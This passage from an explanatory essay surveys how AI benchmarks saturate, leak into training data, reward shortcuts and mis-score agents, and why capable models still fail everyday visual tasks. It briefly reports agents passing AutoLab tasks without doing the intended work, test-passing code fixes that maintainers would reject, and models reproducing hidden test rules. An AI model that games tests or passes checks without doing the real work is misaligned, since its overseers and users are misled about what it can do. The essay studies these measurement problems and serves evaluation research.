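Several popular safeguards against saturation made no measurable difference. Benchmarks that ask for written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English-only tests, but they were also newer. Benchmarks written by experts did hold up better than others of similar age.

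Keeping the questions secret did not measurably slow saturation either, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster. Their conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Secrecy is also meant to prevent contamination, and a score can be free of contamination even on a saturated test.

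### A solved task or a blunt instrument

Saturation can be good news. If a test of reading postcodes is fair and every system scores 99.9 percent, the post office can buy the cheapest one. The five best models on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition math problems, come close to this, with scores between 98.2 and 99.2 percent and an index of 0.92. Unless contamination explains the scores, these models can reliably solve problems of that type.

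LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an even higher index of 0.99, but the best models' scores are clustered around 79 percent. These models still get about a fifth of the test wrong, so the task is not solved, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. Their index cannot distinguish stagnation from a solved task because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, and their 29 saturated benchmarks include both.

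Models' scores can cluster below the maximum because the models share a weakness, because the test is too small to separate them, or because the answer key is wrong. Researchers have to read the failed answers to find out which. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated from many repeated runs that the models of the time could solve less than 70 percent of FrontierMath. Later corrections suggest that faulty problems caused part of the shortfall, which had looked like a limit on the models.

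Humanity's Last Exam had an index of 0.22 in the study, so it still separated the leading models well. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, but by the formula it is one of the less saturated benchmarks. The five scores that OpenAI lists for it range from 73.2 to 97.6 percent, which gives an index of only about 0.18 on 41 problems. Tier 4 still shows that Astra is ahead of older models, but because scores stop at 100 percent, it can't measure how far a stronger model is ahead of Astra.

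Scores on Epoch AI's next test can still rise a lot. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and has to write a proof in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent, and four other models solved none.

This is the strictest selection yet, since it includes only problems that no person or machine had solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who chose the problems, estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of similar quality, which the rules excluded. Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers the score, because a formal proof can be vastly longer than an ordinary one. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved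 five of the 68 problems, for a total of more than $220,000. Epoch left Astra's official score at 3 percent because the extra attempts did not follow the benchmark's fixed rules.

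## Why can a high benchmark score mislead?

Even a benchmark that still separates the best models can mislead, because a model's score can rise without any gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. The model may have trained on the answers or found a shortcut, or its developers may have tuned it to the test. The test may also contain mistakes that favour some models over others.

### Questions the model has already seen

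Contamination usually leaves only indirect traces, but in November 2026 researchers found a model reproducing whole test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four public base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained further on good answers. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and a new question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers, though none were in its input. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one programming problem.

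A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and the reference answer. By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 96 percent of the questions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80 percent of those in GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and less than 1 percent of GSM8K.

When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh, because a model could have solved some of those questions without having seen them. If each model could have solved two thirds of its leaked questions anyway, ERNIE would average about 79.6 and Tencent's Hy3-preview about 79.4. ERNIE would no longer have a clear lead, but it would be far from last.

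The same researchers looked for leaks in models that developers had trained further to carry out tasks. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules from the hidden tests on nine of them, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. In a separate check, the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. It included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the instructions didn't mention them. Harmony textbooks give similar ranges, so this example proves little by itself, but the difference between the two models is harder to dismiss.

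Most contaminated models do not recite questions, so testers also reword each question in a test without changing what it asks. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both versions, and one that memorised the original should do worse on the reworded one. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends choosing the new wording before anyone sees a score, so that testers can't pick whichever changes give the result they want.

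Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this method on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. After a correction for difficulty, models trained on the test questions scored 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the new one, while models trained only on legitimate material showed no real difference. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, even clean models lost about 21 points when the wording changed, so a tester without a clean model for comparison would have suspected all of them. The check missed models trained on the reworded questions, which Xiao and Cheng could detect only by using newly written questions. This gap is serious because *DVD* (2026) reports that training on rewordings alone can inflate scores considerably.

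Among 47 public models, however, contamination hardly changed their ranking. Rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination changes a ranking only if some models have seen much more of the test than others, in which case the test also lacks measurement invariance. The 47 models are old, dating from the time of Llama 3, and ERNIE shows that some models of late 2026 are more contaminated than others.

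### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. People who knew the answer moved slightly when the horse reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping at that signal. His owner did not know he was giving it.

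In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed that language models use a similar shortcut. In the MNLI benchmark, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so a system could get this right just by checking for shared words. Among MNLI's training examples, 2,158 supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to correct a system that relied on it.

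McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 new pairs of sentences, half of which broke the rule. In one such pair, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84 percent on MNLI. On the pairs that broke the rule, BERT and three other systems mostly scored below 10 percent, where guessing would have given 50. BERT got every pair wrong in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent and linguists 97 percent. The crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

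Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8 percent, fixed most of the problem, although BERT still failed on some kinds of sentences that the added pairs didn't include. BERT could therefore use word order, but MNLI had seldom required it to.

### When the score becomes the target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a school's funding depends on an arithmetic exam, its teachers may drill the usual types of question and neglect the rest of mathematics. Scores will rise without anyone cheating, but they will be a worse guide to what the pupils can do.

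AI developers can similarly train on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using its questions, which is known as "benchmaxxing". MaxxBench tests for this by making small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks, and found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, as rewording did on HellaSwag, which could explain part of the drop.

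Developers can also raise their published scores by reporting only their best results. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the models' ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

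The best of several ratings is on average too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

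Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller competitor on the same leaderboard, so they had a reason to look for unfairness. But their experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute. *The Benchmark Trap* also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

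Companies with more models on the Arena also collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, of which 0 to 70 percent came from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, the version with the most Arena data won 49.9 percent of its comparisons, while the version with none won 23.5 percent. Training on Arena data improved performance on other tasks only a little.

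### Tests that reject correct answers

Mistakes in a benchmark usually lower scores, but they can help models that have seen the answers. SWE-bench uses real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of these problems, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most leading AI developers then adopted it as a standard measure of programming ability.

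By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one case, the hidden tests called a function named *get_annotation*, which the bug report never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

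That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the tests' unstated requirements would score at most about 84 percent, so the best models were already close to the limit. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a setting from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but it wasn't requested in the bug report. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Near the limit, a higher score could simply mean that a model had memorized more. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

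According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task whose instructions asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two. The best score had still risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. A model could pass these through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

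### What do benchmarks measure?

A benchmark can have secret questions and a perfect answer key and still not measure the ability it is named after. In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published a review of how well benchmark makers deal with this problem. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each one. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

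About 78 percent of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About 53 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark can be good even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, but anyone who relies on its scores then has to find that evidence themselves.

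Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Well: informal reasoning, tested with school arithmetic problems |
| Measure only that | Partly: the problems also require calculation, and the test has no built-in calculator |
| Choose representative tasks | Mostly: varied problems, checked by people, but no reworded versions |
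| Admit the limits of reused data | Not needed: all the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Badly: no secret questions, and no marker to help developers filter out the file |
| Compare models statistically | Well: a large test and repeated runs |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the test's validity | Partly: no account of how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

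One paper concludes that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that people should be careful about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that their training data included GSM8K problems.

### Tests of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so there are more ways for a score to be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) groups the problems by whether they arise in the tasks, the simulated users or the judges. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks, presumably because some requests called for no change to a booking. In another, success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. Of 55 papers on testing agents, 26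 did not report whether judges agreed more often than they would by chance.

Caban proposes multiplying the shares of validity that survive each stage. If 70 percent survives the first stage, 80 percent the second and 75 percent the third, no more than 42 percent is left. Caban calls this a heuristic, and the result should not be taken literally, because errors can also cancel out. Simulated customers, for example, made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

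Agents sometimes fail because a task is broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traces seven recorded failures to such tasks, most of which sent agents to search engines that no longer worked or to pages that blocked bots. Other tasks are too easy to cheat on. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab that an agent could pass without doing the intended work. Several agents did the work anyway, but a benchmark shouldn't depend on agents choosing not to cheat. Time limits can also exaggerate differences between agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that if most failed attempts ran out of time, a slightly faster agent may score much higher.

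An agent may also pass the tests with code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting about a third of the original human fixes. Some of the AI fixes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since they had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was from 2025.

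### Can a flawed test still rank systems?

Someone choosing between two models may only need a test that ranks the better one higher. Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that when one of two randomly chosen models leads on one benchmark, it also leads on another about three times in four. Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard has a correlation of 98.6 percent with the Arena's human votes. Higher scores have also accompanied more useful work. METR found that maintainers accepted more fixes from newer models, although acceptance may have risen more slowly than scores.

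These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Developers tune their models to the same popular benchmarks, and the samples include both strong and weak models, whereas buyers usually choose among a few strong ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stricter hidden tests for 251 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. Under these tests, all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth place. But the original top five all stayed in the top eight, so the old tests had identified a strong group without reliably showing which agent was best. A manager also can't work out from a ranking what share of the company's bugs an agent will fix.

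### Should researchers look inside the machine?

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that behaviour can reveal only so much about intelligence, and that researchers should study the mechanisms that produce the behaviour instead of chasing high scores. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, for example, MNLI scores did not show whether a system understood the sentences or only checked for shared words, yet the method determines how the system will do on new questions.

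A defender of behavioural tests can answer that they don't require access to a system's internals. Pfungst changed who asked the horse questions, and McCoy and colleagues changed the test sentences. Such tests work on any system, including models whose developers keep the weights private.

Evidence from inside a model can mislead too. Earlier work had shown that BERT matched verbs to their subjects well, so McCoy and colleagues thought it very likely had information about who did what to whom. Yet on every sentence pair with a swapped subject and object, BERT failed to use that information. Someone who found the information inside the network might have wrongly concluded that BERT was using it. To find out whether a mechanism matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the model's answers change, so they still depend on behaviour.

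Behavioural testing also has a weakness, because testers must suspect a shortcut before they can design a test to expose it. Millière's approach might uncover shortcuts that nobody had thought of. Reading a model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal them too, without examining the network's internals, although a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. OpenAI's researchers could see from GPT-5.2's reasoning that it knew about a later version of the software, which they could not have learned from a passing score.

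## Why do systems that pass hard exams fail at tasks people find easy?

Leaked questions and shortcuts can make a weak system look strong, but even systems that earned their high scores fairly make mistakes that few people would. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. A month later, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra was right about only 53.6 percent of everyday scenes, compared with 93.1 percent for people, on questions such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Astra has an uneven ability profile, meaning it far exceeds people on some tasks and does worse than they do on others that seem no harder.

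### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, so evolution has given the human brain highly refined machinery for both, which works without our noticing. Abstract thought, he argued, is perhaps 100,000 years old and feels hard because people are not yet very good at it. He expected faster computers to close the gap, and later estimated that the personal computers of 1999 had about the power of an insect's nervous system and were a million times too weak to match a human brain.

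Some researchers have doubted the observation. According to the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*, Allen Newell had called much the same idea a myth that had grown up in the field in 1983. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, including some that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding 2 and 3, and some that are hard for both, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead. Researchers seldom discuss either kind. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which problems will be hard for AI.

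Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, and the order in which machines gained their abilities supports him. Object recognition evolved long before language, yet systems beat the human error rate on ImageNet in 2015 and took about another decade to pass for people in typed conversation. Moravec's observation is still a useful warning that a task can feel effortless and be very complicated, but each failure needs its own explanation.

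### Counting letters

Language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) traces the mistake to how software prepares text for a model. Before training, a program builds a list of text chunks called tokens, typically by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs together. Common sequences end up as single tokens, so "strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives only each token's identifying number. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from text that happens to spell such words out.

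If this explanation is right, models should have trouble with spelling and word length but not with meaning, and longer tokens should make the trouble worse. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, using English words and random strings, nearly always of matching length. Random strings break into shorter tokens, averaging about 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. Only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference between the words and the strings, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. If the models' problem were unfamiliar text, the random strings should have been harder.

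When they answered without reasoning first, the same models gave the correct length of 98 percent of one-token English words but only 46 percent of words with six or more tokens. But words with more tokens are also longer, which makes counting harder for anyone. *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurred in the word than on how the word was split into tokens. So tokens explain part of the failure, and difficulty with counting itself probably explains some of the rest.

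A model that reasons in steps can work around tokenization by writing a word out one letter at a time and then counting. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models could count the r's in "strawberry" but still failed on slight variants of the question. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained their models on the strawberry question itself, which would correct that answer without teaching the models to count letters in general.

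The failures documented in 2026 mostly concern small or old models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models such as LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and some answered "1" to nearly everything. Larni and colleagues found that accuracy on word length rose with model size, from 70 percent for the smallest of three models in one family to 96 percent for the largest. Citing "strawberry" as something the best models of late 2026 can't do would therefore be a mistake.

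### Clocks and parked cars

Models have had more trouble reading clocks. ClockBench, which Alek Safar built from 180 clock faces of varied design, tests whether models can tell the time and do simple calculations with it. When it launched in September 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3 percent and five people averaged 89.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By spring 2026, the top model was right 50.1 percent of the time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

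Models have probably improved at reading clocks since then. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), a study of image generators, used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude models to read the clocks in generated pictures, and *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 for the same purpose. Researchers would be unlikely to use models this way if the models usually misread ordinary clocks, though many of ClockBench's faces are more unusual.

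A model typically receives a picture as a grid of small patches, each converted into a list of numbers, and learns much of its vision from captions. A caption may mention a clock on a wall but rarely the angle of the minute hand. This training should make a model much better at naming objects than at judging angles, sizes and gaps. Extra reasoning should help little, because the model can only reason about the visual details it has picked up. The leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* fits this prediction. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 percent, while GPT-5 High, which reasons for much longer, scored 11.1 percent.

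Skewed training data added to the errors. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed, probably because advertisers often set clocks to that time. Models reading dials also favoured multiples of ten.

Guo and colleagues' test is a better guide to how models perform in late 2026. It has 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips, such as why someone stops running after a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept only those that any attentive adult could answer and that the reviewers all agreed on. Dropping the disputed questions must have raised the human score. Twenty people then took the test under the same conditions as the models. Astra's score dropped to 6.6 percent without the pictures, so it wasn't simply guessing from the wording. According to Scale Labs, Gemini 4 Argon has since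 taken the lead with 55.4 percent, still far below the human score.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53 percent, the model misread something visible, and in 41 percent it failed to infer something hidden, such as a person's motive. Only 5 percent were mistakes of logic. Astra did worst on questions about whether something could fit or be reached, scoring 22 percent at both medium and maximum reasoning effort.

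They also ran some of the models inside a harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember, see and use during a test. With tools for inspecting the pictures again, Claude Opus 5 improved from 31 to 51 percent. Across four pairings of model and harness, failures fell from 944 to 759. But one kind of mistake, in which the model took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, only fell from 102 cases to 101. Although enlarging a flat picture doesn't add depth to it, people saw the same flat pictures and presumably judged depth from shadows and the familiar sizes of things.

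### Common sense and irrelevant details

People seldom write down what everyone knows. Newspapers report car crashes, but they don't report that a cup stayed where someone put it. A model trained on text might therefore lack everyday facts that no author thought worth mentioning. If so, it should do badly on written questions that depend on them.

For a while, AI models did worse than people on SimpleBench, which has 213 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, each with six possible answers (Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*). Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in 2024. A later leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 76.4 percent, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records 86.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The SimpleBench website was titled *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, but by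 late November its makers had crossed out "Still Surpasses".

Each of the nine people answered only 25 questions, so their average has a margin of error of at least five points, and the best models have only matched it. Even so, the lack of written common sense was a smaller obstacle than many people expected. Either the text contains enough common sense after all, or models can work it out from what is there. The parked cars example shows that a model can do well on written questions about physical situations and still misjudge those situations when it sees them.

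Irrelevant details have also caused mistakes. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added remarks that didn't affect the answer to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview and by as much as 65 for weaker models.

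Those models are now two years old, but changes in wording still matter. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave 21 models reworded versions of the GSM8K problems. The median model solved 93.8 percent of the problems in their original wording. It solved 97.8 percent in at least one wording, but only 77.8 percent in every wording. A teacher would be surprised if a pupil's arithmetic varied this much with the phrasing, but the researchers would have to test people on the same versions to know how unusual it is.

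### Household robots

Robots are the closest match to what Moravec had in mind. Stanford HAI notes that they still struggle in unstructured environments, which include most homes. Engineers can set up a factory so that each part is in the same place every time, but people move things around in a kitchen, and a robot looking for a mug may have to find it behind the toaster.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on 50 household chores in a simulated home. The winning system earned 26 percent of the available credit. The organisers had supplied about 10,000 demonstrations in which people operated the simulated robot remotely. So the robot's body could do the chores, and the difficulty was controlling it. That result is a year old, so the robots of late 2026 may well do better.

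AI systems probably struggle with chores for two main reasons. The web contains a huge amount of text but very few records of the forces and joint angles involved in loading a dishwasher, so developers have to collect such data by operating robots. Chores also involve many steps, so small risks of error add up. If a robot has a 98 percent chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 50-step chore only about 36 percent of the time.

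### Answers that a program can check

Developers also choose which skills to train. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer. This should make models strongest in mathematics and programming, and weaker on questions that need human judgment to check, such as whether a kitchen is tidy or a smile is polite.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this only loosely. Astra trailed people by 43 points on social questions, the largest gap in any of the four areas. But it trailed by almost as much, 41 points, on physical and spatial questions, even though these can have definite answers, such as whether a car fits into a space.

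*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a different reason why code and proofs go well. If a request has many equally good responses, the input doesn't determine the output, and no amount of training will let a model predict which response a person would give. This uncertainty, which the paper measures as the entropy of the output given the input, limits how reliable a model can become. The theory may apply to creative writing, but it can't explain the failures in this section, because a task such as reading a clock has only one right answer.

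The training explanation doesn't easily account for clocks either. A program can draw millions of clock faces and check every answer, so developers could have trained the skill at any time. Presumably they didn't think it worth the trouble, which is close to Narayanan's point. After ClockBench drew attention to the problem, the best score almost quadrupled in well under a year. If developers' priorities are the main cause, failures that are easy to check should disappear soon after they become famous, as the "strawberry" failure did, while less famous ones remain.

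### Easy for whom?

A test built around what computers do well might ask people to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads or repeat a page of text after one reading, and nearly everyone would fail. Few would take that as evidence that people lack intelligence, so a defender of AI systems could ask why misreading a clock should be stronger evidence that those systems lack it.

People have blind spots too, some of them very similar to those of AI systems. In 1976 the psychologist Alice Healy asked readers to mark every *t* in a passage and found that they were especially likely to miss the one in "the". Skilled readers take in very common words as units, much as a language model takes in tokens. In a well-known French study, 97 primary-school pupils were asked the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and 76 answered by combining the numbers. Adults see two squares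 in Edward Adelson's chequerboard picture as very different shades of grey, even after learning that they are identical, whereas a program can detect the match by comparing the pixels.

Researchers also deliberately search for questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's benchmark of elementary tasks, started from embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media. The researchers then wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The questions also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. As with Humanity's Last Exam, questions selected this way can't show how common the failures are. Guo and colleagues instead chose questions for clarity and human agreement, so this objection applies less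 to their results.

These replies answer the claim that a single silly mistake proves a machine isn't intelligent. The mistakes still matter, because employers and teachers know much less about where machines go wrong than about where people do.

### Could the system have done it under other conditions?

Linguists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they actually do on a given occasion). A tired speaker who muddles a sentence still knows the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. When a young child fails a test, psychologists ask whether the child misunderstood the instructions or got bored, but people more readily conclude that a machine that fails lacks the ability.

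Firestone's work with Zhenglong Zhou suggests that testing people and networks differently can exaggerate the difference in how they see. Engineers had made images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a network confidently labels as, say, a particular animal. These images seemed to show that the network saw nothing like a person does, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people could say that they saw a pattern. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label the network had chosen, they guessed correctly much more often than expected by chance.

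Test conditions still greatly affect how well models perform. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. Claude got 98.6 percent right with a full set of instructions and 50.1 percent with a reduced set. A researcher who had tried only the reduced set might have concluded that the model's vision was too coarse for the task.

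Kelly and colleagues' scoring distinguishes having an ability from using it reliably. They arranged 544 questions in groups of four similar ones and tested 18 models. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, and given several tries they solved at least one question in every group. But when every try at every question in a group had to be right, they averaged 85.8 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. These models mostly have the abilities tested but don't use them reliably, and the unreliability matters more to someone who wants a machine to read medicine labels unsupervised.

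A system's defender could blame the test conditions for any failure, just as a critic can call any winning method narrow. The defender should therefore name a change that would let the system succeed, and then try it. Better instructions were enough to fix the eye-chart failures. Researchers tried allowing more reasoning and a closer look at the pictures to fix the depth mistakes in Guo and colleagues' test, but neither helped much, so those mistakes more likely reflect a real lack of ability.

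A test can also overestimate a model's competence, because one correct answer, like one wrong answer, is not conclusive. On GSM8K, the median model failed at least one other wording of 18 percent of the questions it had answered correctly.

### Is the pattern shrinking or moving?

Scores on fixed tests are rising quickly, but possibly because developers correct each failure after it becomes known. Guo and colleagues' results are more informative because nobody could have trained on their unpublished questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 percent, Opus 5 scored 30.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6, while OpenAI's Sol models went from 30.0 percent to 31.2 and then 46.6. These gains suggest that models are getting better at everyday visual judgment. GPT-6 Astra also needs fewer actions than people to finish the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

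The best-known failures have also changed. In 2024 the standard examples were text problems, such as "strawberry" and the kiwis. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. As more people get to try robots, mistakes in handling objects may become the next standard examples.

Tests built by searching for failures can't show whether models are getting better at easy tasks in general or developers are only fixing well-known mistakes, because a determined searcher will nearly always find some failures. A better study would draw everyday tasks at random, for instance by having a thousand people log the small judgments they make in a day, and give a secret sample of these to people and to each new generation of models. If models are improving in general, they will fail fewer of these tasks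 each year. If developers are only fixing well-known mistakes, scores on published tests will rise while failures on the secret sample stay about as common.

Researchers could also record how many tries a tester needs to find a question that most people can answer and a model cannot. When Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in May and June 2026, they needed at most four tries per model to make at least one of five models fail. If the same search took forty tries in 2027, that would be good evidence of progress, even if the testers still found a list of absurd mistakes.

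## Can a test stay easy for people and hard for machines?

Since 2019, François Chollet has been looking for tasks that people can do and machines can't. That year he published a set of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. He and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles and has published two harder versions. The first version remained hard for machines for about five years. On the third, the best score rose from under 1 percent to almost 100 percent in less than six months.

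### A puzzle and its solution

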